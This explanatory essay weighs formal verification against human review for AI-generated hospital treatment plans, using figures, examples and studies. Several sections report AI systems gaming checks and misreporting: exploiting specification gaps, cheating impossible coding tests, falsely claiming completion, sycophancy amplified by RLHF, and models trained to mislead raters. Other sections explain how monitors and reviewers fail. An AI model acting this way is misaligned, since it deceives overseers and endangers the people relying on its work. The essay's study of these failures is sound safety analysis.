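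In one case, agents had to find the faulty section of a power line from indicators that register a fault current. Three agents named the same section, which fitted both the indicator readings and the pattern of customer complaints. The checking program rejected all three answers because it counted one point too many as on the current's path. The benchmark's self-test had missed this error because its reference solver and checking program used the same function, so their results agreed. Philipp's two checkers would agree about a mistake in their common specification for the same reason.

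Trashchenkov recommends suspecting a task when every agent fails it, but inspecting it before concluding that it is flawed, since the agents may share a weakness. All three agents failed one task about scheduling energy storage in the same way, and the task turned out to be sound. He adds that the rule works only while failures on sound tasks are rare.

As an invented example, suppose 2 per cent of tasks have a defect that makes every agent fail, and three agents attempt each task.

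| How the agents fail sound tasks | Chance that a unanimous failure means a defect |
|---|---|
| Each fails 5%, independently | 99% |
| Each fails 5%, with half of the failures shared by all three | 45% |
| Each fails 50%, independently | 14% |

A more serious limitation for the hospital is that the rule, like doctors' complaints about refused plans, exposes only checks that are too strict. If a specification accepts harmful plans, every AI system passes, just as they all would if the specification and the plans were both good.

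### Seventy-eight minutes in July 2024

A validator at the security company CrowdStrike passed a harmful file because of a false assumption. CrowdStrike's Falcon software includes a sensor, a program that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. The company frequently sends sensors data files that describe new attack techniques. Before publishing a file, it uses a program called the Content Validator to check that the file is well formed.

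In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could use a new type of data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type listed 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The validator relied on the definition, so its model of the machines that would use the data was wrong.

Testing didn't reveal the mismatch because every test file used a wildcard for the 21st value, and a wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't have to read that value. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the new type passed a stress test on 5 March, and that four files of this type were released in March and April and worked as expected. The company cited those successes as one reason for trusting the next release. But none of the four files used the 21st value, so their success was no evidence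 that the sensor could read it.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike published a file that did use it. The validator passed the file. Sensors tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later.

By then the file had reached about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but roughly 109,000 for every minute the file was available. Many restarted and crashed repeatedly. The outage disrupted hospitals, banks and shops, and ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* adds that it grounded flights and took television channels off the air.

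Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later but didn't repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of sensors were back online by the afternoon of 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, with a normal weekly variation of about 1 per cent. Recovery took ten days, nearly 200 times as long as the error was live.

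This validator didn't check proofs, and a better test could have found the mismatch, but the failure is still a useful guide to how quickly errors are discovered. Few failures are as easy to notice, because computers stopped working at once and their owners complained. A certified overdose may look like the progress of the patient's illness, so a hospital would probably need much longer than 78 minutes to discover one.

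CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by releasing the file to a few machines first. It already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to other customers. It began doing this for data files only after the outage, with a waiting period between stages. If it had stopped after a first stage covering 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A hospital group could also introduce a new patient model in stages, but the waiting period has to be long enough for the harm to show.

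The repair also shows why it helps to have only one thing to fix. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike developed a patch for its build tools that counts the inputs each type of data supplies. The company used it to confirm that no other type, on any platform, had the same mismatch, and put the patch into regular use eight days later.

Rechecking old plans against a corrected patient model would also be fast. If the verifier needs one second per plan, a thousand computers can check a million plans in 17 minutes. The hospital can then call in the patients whose plans no longer pass. This works only if the hospital has kept the plans and the patient data behind them, and the recheck will miss any error that remains in the corrected model.

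### The cost of reading a million plans

If a pharmacist needs five minutes to review a plan, reviewing a million plans takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 50 full-time pharmacists. One pharmacist can just about review 100 plans a day, but 100,000 a day would require more than a thousand pharmacists working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else.

Hospitals review prescriptions one by one at considerable scale. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes what pharmacists are supposed to consider for each order, including the dose, how often the patient takes it, and the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines. The study notes that inspectors of American hospitals expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order before anyone dispenses the drug. One exception is when a patient is so ill that waiting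 for the review could do harm.

Busy reviewers probably make more mistakes, although the evidence here is weak. *Identifying dispensing errors in pharmacies in a medical science school*, a study at a hospital complex in Trinidad and Tobago, found errors in 1.2 per cent of prescriptions at the inpatient pharmacy, 2.3 per cent at the children's pharmacy and 2.6 per cent at the adult outpatient pharmacy, where high workload was most evident. At most four pharmacists there served an average of 254 patients in eight hours, which left no more than about seven and a half minutes of a pharmacist's time per patient. But the three pharmacies differed in other ways, and the errors included missing items and wrong names as well as mistakes about drugs.

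In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey of pharmacists in Nebraska, a third said they had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months. They attributed most problems to workloads that made them rush and check medicines less carefully. One wrote that most of the errors they remembered "were under horrendous workloads." We can't tell from these self-reports, or from the Trinidad figures, how quickly accuracy falls as work increases.

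The earlier calculation assumed that the pharmacists' error rate stays at 0.1 per cent as the number of plans grows, which requires the hospital to hire more pharmacists in proportion. Suppose 2 per cent of plans are harmful before review and pharmacists with enough time miss 5 per cent of those, which gives the 0.1 per cent. If volume doubles to two million plans and the number of pharmacists doesn't change, the hospital has two obvious options.

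The hospital can review half of the plans and let the rest through unread. The pharmacists then miss 1,000 harmful plans among those they read, and another 20,000 pass without review, so doubling the volume increases the number of harmful plans that get through 21-fold. The pharmacists could instead read every plan but spend half as long on each. If this doubles their miss rate to 10 per cent, 4,000 harmful plans get through. Rushing is better than skipping half of the plans at random unless it raises the miss rate above 52.5 per cent, though the hospital could improve on both by giving the riskiest plans more time.

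Overwork also makes errors less independent, because when a ward is short of staff, all its pharmacists are tired in the same week. Suppose the hospital's error rate is 0.05 per cent in a good year and 0.15 per cent in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The expected number of harmful plans in a million is still 1,000, but the standard deviation rises from 32 to about 500.

A specification takes about the same work to write and audit whether it covers a thousand plans or a hundred million. The 83,000 hours needed to read a million plans would be enough for 50 people to spend a year looking for mistakes in the specification. The benefit of an audit grows with volume. Halving the 1 per cent chance of a specification error prevents an expected 500 harmful plans in a million, and 50,000 in a hundred million.

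## What happens as AI systems grow more capable

An AI system might write one plan per patient and submit it. A more capable system can write hundreds, try them against the check and submit the one that does best. Developers can also train a system on the plans that passed, so that it writes more like them. Optimisation pressure is the strength of this searching and training. It can raise the rate of false acceptances even if the pharmacists and the specification don't change, because it changes which plans reach them.

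### Choosing the best-rated plan

Suppose the system writes 100 plans for a patient, a pharmacist scores each one, and the hospital uses the plan with the highest score. Each score is the plan's real quality plus the pharmacist's error. Her errors are independent and average zero, so she favours no particular kind of plan. But the hospital is more likely to choose a plan that she overrates.

If quality and error both follow bell curves, with variances σ_Q² and σ_E², the share of the winner's lead that comes from error is on average:

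σ_E² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

If the plans' true quality and the scoring error have equal variances, half of the apparent gain from picking the highest-scoring plan is error. For example, if both have a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of 100 plans scores about 3.5 points above the average plan but is only about 1.8 points better.

If k pharmacists score every plan and the hospital averages their scores, the variance of independent errors falls to σ_E²/k. If plan quality and a single pharmacist's error have equal variance, the share of the gain that is error falls to 1/(1 + k), or a fifth with four pharmacists. The winning plan is also better, at about 2.2 points above average.

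Averaging doesn't remove errors that the pharmacists share. If a fifth of the error variance is shared, error still makes up 29 per cent of the gain with four pharmacists, and never falls below about 17 per cent however many the hospital hires. Only shared errors that differ between plans matter here, because a bias that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change which plan scores highest.

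In this example, searching harder still finds better plans, though the scores exaggerate the improvement. This result depends on the errors following a bell curve, where enormous errors practically never happen.

### Rare but enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out what happens when enormous errors are more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

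In one version of their model, an output's rating is again its quality plus an independent error, and a developer accepts only outputs rated above a threshold. The effect of raising the threshold depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted outputs keeps rising indefinitely as the acceptance threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and quality a much lighter one, average quality eventually falls back to that of unselected outputs. This happens because an output can clear a very high threshold through either great quality or a large error. When large errors are far more common than great quality, almost all accepted outputs passed because of error.

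Searching through more plans can lead to a worse choice. Suppose scores are accurate except that one plan in 1,000 triggers a display fault that adds 10 points. A search through 100 plans usually finds no faulty plans, and the winner is about 2.5 points better than average. A search through 10,000 finds about ten faulty plans, and one of them wins. It is only about 1.5 points better than average, even though the search also found a plan 3.9 points better than average. Because the fault always adds 10 points, a vast search would eventually find good plans among the faulty ones, but with a heavy-tailed error, a larger search can always find a rarer, larger fault.

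Kwa and colleagues also tested a small and a medium-sized reward model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one sample of 30,000 random texts was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring texts found only modest gains. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues measured the spread of scores rather than of errors, and they concede that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

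Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, don't need that independence. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system to score well with a reward model. They prove that choosing the best-scoring of N drafts changes the rate of flattery by exactly:

N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Here A is 1 if a draft agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of drafts that score no higher than this one. As N grows, the formula depends increasingly on the highest-scoring drafts. Suppose 5 per cent of all drafts agree with the false belief, but half of the highest-scoring 1 per cent do. A program that submits a single draft will submit one that agrees 5 per cent of the time. A program that submits the highest-scoring of 500 drafts almost always picks from the top 1 per cent, so its submission agrees about half the time.

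Optimisation amplifies an existing bias towards flattery rather than creating one, but weak optimisation can hide it. Flattering answers may score worse on average while a few of them score extremely well. In that case, a little optimisation reduces flattery and a lot increases it, so a developer who tested only weak optimisation would wrongly conclude that optimisation reduces flattery. If an AI system already gives the same answer whatever the user believes, there is almost no bias to amplify.

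### Passing honestly or through the gap

A verifier gives no scores, so a plan can't win by being slightly overrated. But an AI system can keep submitting plans until one passes. Suppose each attempt has probability s of passing because the plan is safe, and probability g of passing through the specification gap. The share of accepted plans that exploit the gap is then:

g / (s + g)

The table keeps g at 0.1 per cent and makes the task harder.

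| Chance of an honest pass per attempt | Average attempts until a pass | Accepted plans that exploit the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 91 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 909 | 91% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

The specification is the same in every row. A hospital that tested its verifier on easy cases would find that 99 per cent of certified plans were sound, but it would learn little about how often certified plans are sound for patients for whom a safe plan is hard to find.

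Greater capability doesn't necessarily make this worse. On any given task, a more capable system is more likely to find an honest solution, which raises s and lowers the share of accepted plans that exploit the gap. But people give more capable systems harder tasks, which can lower s again. A more capable system may also be better at finding the gap, and if s and g both double, the share doesn't change.

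The formula also works for pharmacists, with g as the chance that an attempt is harmful and convinces the pharmacist. But a pharmacist who has rejected 900 plans for one patient will wonder why there are so many, and reviewing them at five minutes each takes her 75 hours. The verifier takes one second per plan, so it can check all 900 in 15 minutes. The AI system may also have its own copy of the verifier, in which case the hospital never sees the failed attempts.

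A limit on attempts would help. With 50 attempts, the system still succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time on a task where each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of an honest pass, while it exploits the gap on an impossible task only about 5 per cent of the time. But the search can also happen during training. If a developer trains the system on its accepted plans from the fourth row until it writes only plans like those, 91 per cent of its plans will exploit the gap at the first attempt.

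Impossible coding tasks, where every pass is false, provide some evidence that AI systems exploit both the programs that check their work and the people who read about it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures on such tasks from the developers' own reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which system is more honest. They also don't show how often either system cheats when an honest solution exists.

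Bowkis and colleagues also cite work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They report that reward hacking seems to get worse on harder tasks. The formula would predict this increase even if the systems' inclination to cheat stayed the same.

### Asking raters the questions they get wrong

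An AI system that needs people's approval can also influence which questions they are asked. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025), of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), studies this problem in debate, where two AI systems argue about a claim and people answer the small questions that the argument depends on.

He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that no one knows which ones. This could mean a fraction of the questions people normally receive or of the questions trained debaters ask them, which may be very different. Raters may be wrong about only one ordinary question in 1,000, but if half of the debaters' questions come from that small set, the raters will be wrong on at least half of what the debaters ask.

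A limit on how far the questions shift would limit the damage. If no question becomes more than K times as common as it is normally, then:

error rate on the debaters' questions ≤ K × ε

With ε at one in 1,000, a tenfold shift gives at most 1 per cent. A thousandfold shift gives no protection at all.

Irving proposes making the debate itself robust to such errors. Alice, one of the AI systems, argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Before they begin, Bob chooses a set of questions on which he may rewrite the raters' answers however he likes. The set can contain at most a fraction ε of ordinary questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives every set of errors of that size.

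In the hospital, Alice might argue that a plan is safe because a pharmacist confirmed the patient's kidney function. If questions about that kind of patient are rare enough, Bob can reverse the pharmacist's answer, and Alice loses. She needs a second argument, perhaps based on a measured blood level, that the same small set of possible mistakes wouldn't undermine.

Bob's set would be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Testing Cliff on a random sample of ordinary questions shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff must have worked out his whole strategy in advance, which Irving says could be very hard.

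Wei Dai, replying to the post, asked how anyone could determine ε, since many of the important questions have no correct answers to compare with people's. He also offered a pessimistic analogy, in which the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and an oracle answers such questions correctly for all but a tiny fraction of programs. Every program relevant to this one may fall within that fraction. If so, Bob can overrule the oracle on all of them, and Alice can't establish anything she couldn't have proved alone.

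Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, but it has a medical version. Patients with one rare kidney disease may account for fewer than one question in 1,000. If Bob can rewrite every answer about them, the protocol will reject every plan for them, which avoids false acceptances but leaves these patients without any help.

Irving replied that developers could get some idea of ε by comparing the usual answers with those from larger teams, whose extra expertise and time can sometimes make them more accurate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". It sets the safety margin near the largest value that still allows useful progress, and if people make more mistakes than that, the guarantee fails.

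He does identify something a hospital could use without any debate. The questions a trained AI system asks are on record, even though nobody may know exactly which questions people normally receive. The hospital can test its pharmacists on a sample of the recorded questions instead of relying on their general error rate. It would have to repeat the test whenever further training changed the questions.

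### Training that made wrong answers convincing

Irving is concerned about which questions reach raters. Training can also change how convincing the answers are. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training could do this without anyone intending it.

The researchers trained small language models on two tasks, using stand-ins for human judgment. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The stand-ins were two reward models trained on human ratings, each used in a separate version of the experiment. In the second task, a model wrote programs for competition problems. The stand-in was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

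Real people then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each passage question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the two versions of the passage task and by 14.3 points on programs, but the share of correct outputs barely rose.

The rise in false acceptances is more worrying. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one version of the passage task and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent in the other. For programs, it rose by about 18 percentage points. The trained models made up or selectively quoted evidence, and they wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

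Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages. A model trained this way can learn only how to sound right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

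Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on one of the two passage versions, this time using the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original effect still didn't return.

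This greatly weakens the passage results as evidence about normal training, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human judging or retrain the programming model. The original paper's first author defended withholding the passages from the reward model on the grounds that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either. Both sides accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The critics note that this has already happened in deployed systems, though the feedback came from users rather than paid raters.

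The criticism also suggests that the effect is likely when a model has no honest way to score well. The model that could read the passage improved by becoming more accurate, but the model that couldn't read it had no such option, because the shortened passages pushed s in the earlier formula close to the level of guessing. A much more capable AI system working on a problem that nobody can solve would be in a position similar to the second model's, even with perfect training code.

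Later experiments had similar results, with some complications. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48 per cent. But on questions meant to test political neutrality, vague wording rose by about 10 per cent, empty rhetoric by about 6 per cent, and unverified claims and true but misleading statements by about 4 per cent each.

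*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied a model trained to be persuasive and found that its fabrications became more obvious as training went on. A fixed version of the model, used as a judge, detected the later fabrications more easily, so optimisation doesn't always make errors harder to spot. But successive versions of the model got worse at judging the same fabrications. A developer who used the latest version to check its own claims would be relying on a judge that training had made worse at detecting fabrications.

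### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues, who also work at AISI, apply these concerns to AI systems that do safety research. Some developers hope to have AI agents study whether the next generation of agents is safe, and to hand over more of this work as the agents improve. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the research.

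Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice, so the ones that remain are those reviewers are least likely to catch. Some won't resemble human mistakes. An agent testing whether another AI system is scheming might name the test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to that system. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

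Errors in AI-written research may also be less independent than errors in human research, because the agents share training data and often the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. If all ten rely on the same theory of what drives the system's behaviour, and the theory has a 5 per cent chance of being false in a way that makes them all wrong, that chance is at least one in 20. More papers based on the same theory would not reduce this minimum.

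Scientists have made shared mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues mention the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists could keep testing that idea until they abandoned it, because a wrong theory of light didn't hurt anyone. If a wrong assessment leads people to deploy a dangerous AI system, they might not have time to correct the mistake.

This is an argument rather than a measurement, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch. It also applies mainly to tasks without clear criteria for success, where people's judgment is systematically flawed. That favours formal verification, because mathematical proofs can be checked against clear criteria, but the argument still applies to deciding whether a specification captures what people want. If AI systems take over that decision, a mistake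 that reviewers can't see could end up in the specification, on which every proof relies.

### Satisfying a specification instead of maximising it

Dalrymple and colleagues partly address the problem of optimisation pressure by requiring safety specifications that an AI system can satisfy completely. Any score in a specification must have an upper limit. Once a plan meets the requirements, the system gains nothing by finding a more extreme one.

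The dosing example shows how much this can matter. The faulty patient model passes doses of up to 2,880 milligrams a day for everyone, but suppose the 30 per cent of patients with weak kidneys can tolerate only 1,152. The table compares three ways of choosing among the plans that pass. The first row uses the earlier assumption that ordinary plans exceed the true limit for one in ten of these patients.

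| How the AI system chooses a dose | Harmful plans among patients with weak kidneys | Harmful plans among all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plans, much like a doctor's | 10% | 3% |
| Any passing dose, at random | 60% | 18% |
| The highest passing dose | 100% | 30% |

A system that submits the first reasonable plan to pass does far less damage than one that pushes every dose to the limit. But the hospital also wants the drug to work, so it may ask for the most effective plan that passes. If the model predicts that higher doses work better, the system will then choose the highest permitted dose for every patient. Asking for the most effective plan rewards extreme doses even though the specification no longer does. To avoid this, the hospital would have to accept plans that are effective enough.

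Accepting any plan that is good enough works only if honest plans can easily meet the standard. Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold model could describe a system that picks at random among acceptable actions. If the threshold is very high and the errors have heavy tails, such a system does no better than one that doesn't select at all. Stopping at the first plan that passed also failed on the hardest tasks in the earlier table, where the system exploited the gap 91 per cent of the time.

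This defence isn't unique to formal specifications, because raters can also say yes or no instead of giving a score. A pharmacist who approves the first adequate plan instead of choosing the best of 100 avoids much of the selection for error described earlier.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgment well in normal situations but diverge from that judgment once a system optimises for the stand-in. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially for systems that are good at optimising or planning.

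### How the harm changes under pressure

If a specification has no gap, no harmful plan will pass, however long a system searches for one. Repeated attempts and confident explanations don't change the verifier's result either. However much training human raters receive, they can still approve a harmful plan because they make a mistake, get tired or find the explanation convincing.

If there is a gap, its size when people first measure it is a poor guide to later harm. In the earlier comparison over a million plans, the specification had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, in which case 10 per cent of plans would be harmful. If a more capable system pushes that 10 per cent towards 100, the expected number of harmful plans rises from 1,000 to nearly 10,000. It can't go above 10,000 unless the chance of a wrong specification rises too. But all of the harm still falls in the case where the specification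 is wrong, and that case now produces nearly a million harmful plans instead of 100,000.

Raters have no comparable ceiling. In the earlier panel, any of the five raters could stop a plan, so if their errors were independent, only one harmful plan in 100,000 got past them all. But if one harmful plan in 50 depends on pharmacology that none of them understands, and they all approve those plans, the panel misses about one in 50. That share grows as the AI system's knowledge moves further beyond what people know.

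The hospital's reviewers could refuse any treatment plan they don't understand. This would keep false acceptances low, but it would also rule out treatments that only the AI system could have found, and those may be the main reason for using it. The hospital would face constant pressure to make exceptions, particularly if most of the unfamiliar plans it had approved had worked.

The ceiling on a specification's expected harm is only as reliable as the 1 per cent estimate behind it, and growing capability could raise or lower that estimate. A hospital that asks AI systems to manage whole treatments instead of single drugs will find the specification harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues expect more capable AI to help, for instance by generating cases on which two candidate specifications disagree, so that people can decide which is right. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that when AI agents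 design their own safety measures, flaws in those measures are likely to be harder to spot than flaws in measures designed by people, and will spread to all later work that optimises for those measures.

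## Containing a specification error: monitors, several specifications and human review

Nobody can be sure that the hospital's specification and patient model are free of mistakes, so the hospital needs ways to limit the damage from a mistake it hasn't found. It can watch patients for signs that the model is wrong, require each plan to meet several specifications, or have a pharmacist review the plans as well.

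### Comparing predictions with measurements

Suppose the AI system controls a drip, and a nurse measures the drug in the patient's blood every four hours. A runtime monitor compares each measurement with the patient model's prediction. If the measurement is more than 25 per cent above the prediction, the monitor switches control of the drip to a simpler program.

The table shows what would happen to the patient with weak kidneys on 2,400 milligrams a day if nobody intervened. As before, the drug spreads through 40 litres of fluid, and the limit is 20 milligrams per litre.

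| Hours on the drip | Predicted level (mg per litre) | Actual level (mg per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| 12 | 13.9 | 21.4 |
| 24 | 16.2 | 31.8 |

After 4 hours her level is 18 per cent above the prediction, which is within the monitor's tolerance. After 8 hours it is 36 per cent above, and the monitor intervenes about three hours before she would have passed the limit. This works even if nobody suspects a problem with her kidneys. But if the nurse took blood only once a day, the first measurement would already be far over the limit.

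Engineers call this arrangement a simplex architecture. An advanced controller normally does the work, and a simple, trusted controller takes over when something looks wrong. In the hospital, the trusted controller could give the earlier cautious dose of 480 milligrams a day. This also leaves less to prove about the AI system, because the verifier only has to show that the simple controller could still keep the patient safe one or two steps from now, rather than that a plan is safe for a month.

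The cautious fallback dose may be too low to work, so the patient could go without effective treatment until a doctor steps in. The hospital also has to be able to interrupt the treatment. If she receives the whole day's dose in one injection, the first measurement comes too late to stop it.

### Guarantees that expire

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at each step, their discount gives 99 per cent confidence over ten steps and 37 per cent over a thousand. But confidence across a hundred ten-step guarantees in a row is also 37 per cent, unless someone learns something between periods.

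Suppose the hospital has no monitor, but the verifier certifies the drip for only four hours at a time, starting from the latest blood measurement. At hour 8 the patient's level is 15.9. The faulty model predicts 16.2 by hour 12, so the verifier renews the certificate. Her level reaches 21.4, which is over the limit, so the verifier does not renew the certificate again. The last guarantee was false, but her level goes only slightly over the limit instead of reaching 42.

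Using the same measurements, the monitor would have stopped the drip four hours earlier, because it compares each measurement with the earlier prediction. Renewing the guarantee discards that prediction and starts again from the new level. The hospital therefore gains more from short guarantees if it also checks how accurate the previous guarantee's prediction was.

### Why a guaranteed system would need a monitor

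Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but that it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee.

The usual reply is that the proof holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for evidence that the model is wrong. Ammann describes monitoring as "defense-in-depth", meaning an extra layer of protection in case another fails. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, make the same argument about a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A monitor is redundant if the safety case is sound, but engineers add one because the safety case may be flawed.

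This is a good reason to have a monitor, but anyone who gives it concedes part of the objection. People who plan for the model to fail shouldn't describe the proof as an unconditional guarantee.

### What a monitor misses

A monitor can detect a wrong prediction but not a wrong definition of harm. If the specification sets a blood level limit of 20 milligrams per litre but the drug harms frail patients at 12, a frail patient's level can match every prediction while the drug injures her, and the monitor will not raise an alarm.

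Even when a monitor detects the right problem, another part of the system may not act on it. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 2005 Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in which two engines ran out of fuel while other tanks held plenty. The aircraft's two computers for moving fuel between tanks both had known faults, and it relied on whichever was "healthiest". That computer gave correct commands but couldn't transmit them to the pumps.

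A separate device measured the fuel and could warn of a low level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The warning therefore depended on the same faulty health check that had left the wrong computer in charge. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, and suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

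False alarms can be dangerous too. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated a roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was in fact rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers specified, which shows that a monitor's specification can also be wrong.

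The designers of a monitor therefore have to decide which assumptions matter. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested under certain conditions. If visibility deteriorates, the car has to detect the change and determine how it affects safety. Zou warns that the monitor, the planning software and the safety case may all encode different assumptions. If they do, a monitor that raises no alarm may show only that its own assumptions still hold.

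### Requiring several specifications to approve

The hospital could have several teams write specifications and accept a plan only if it passes all of them. A harmful plan then gets through only if it lies in every team's specification gap:

combined gap = gap₁ ∩ gap₂ ∩ … ∩ gapₖ

Suppose one team's specification leaves out weak kidneys, and another's leaves out an older prescription that can halve how fast the body clears the new drug. Each specification catches many of the overdoses that the other misses. But a patient may have weak kidneys and also take the older drug. The table shows the predicted blood level for such a patient on 800 milligrams of the new drug a day.

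| What the model includes | Clearance (litres an hour) | Level (mg per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction only | 3.0 | 11 |
| Weak kidneys only | 2.4 | 14 |
| Both | 1.2 | 28 |

Both teams' specifications approve the plan, although her real level will be well above 20. The teams made different mistakes, but both specifications miss this case.

If all the teams omit the same thing, the extra specifications don't help. Suppose each specification has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, and a fifth of that chance comes from something every team would overlook. However many specifications the hospital commissions, the chance that they all share a serious mistake can't fall below 0.2 per cent.

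Each additional specification also leads the hospital to refuse more good plans. If a plan must pass five specifications, and each wrongly refuses 10 per cent of good plans independently of the others, the hospital loses 41 per cent of its good plans. It could instead accept any plan that passes a majority of the specifications, but then a harmful plan would get through if only three of the five wrongly passed it.

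### Weighing many models by the evidence

The hospital could use measurements to judge which models are plausible, instead of treating them all equally. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed Bayesian systems that consider many possible explanations of the data and block an action if a plausible one predicts harm.

Suppose the system starts with a 1 per cent probability that a patient has weak kidneys. A blood test then gives a result that is 50 times as likely with weak kidneys as with healthy ones. The odds go from 1:99 to 50:99, so the probability rises to about 34 per cent. If the system must refuse any dose that would be harmful under an explanation with a probability of at least 1 per cent, it refuses 2,400 milligrams both before and after the test, and the hospital doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

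This protects patients only from possibilities the system considers. Bayesian updating multiplies a starting probability by the strength of the evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. If every explanation leaves out the older prescription, no measurement can make a drug interaction more probable. The system may still lower the dose by luck, if it wrongly attributes a high drug level in the blood to weak kidneys. But if the two drugs together damage the heart without changing the blood level, the measurements will fit the wrong explanations perfectly.

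ARIA's programme aims for a modelling language that can also express what Ammann calls Knightian uncertainty, where people list possibilities without assigning them probabilities, as in the cautious models of human behaviour described earlier. People then wouldn't have to invent a probability for weak kidneys, but someone would still have to list them as a possibility.

### Whether AI-written versions fail independently

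Writing several specifications used to take a lot of work, but AI systems can now write dozens in an afternoon. The benefit depends on whether those specifications contain different mistakes. Two experiments from 2026 tested this for programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The new experiment used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs.

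The other 21 tended to fail on the same inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Using different programming languages didn't prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were in different languages and had each failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

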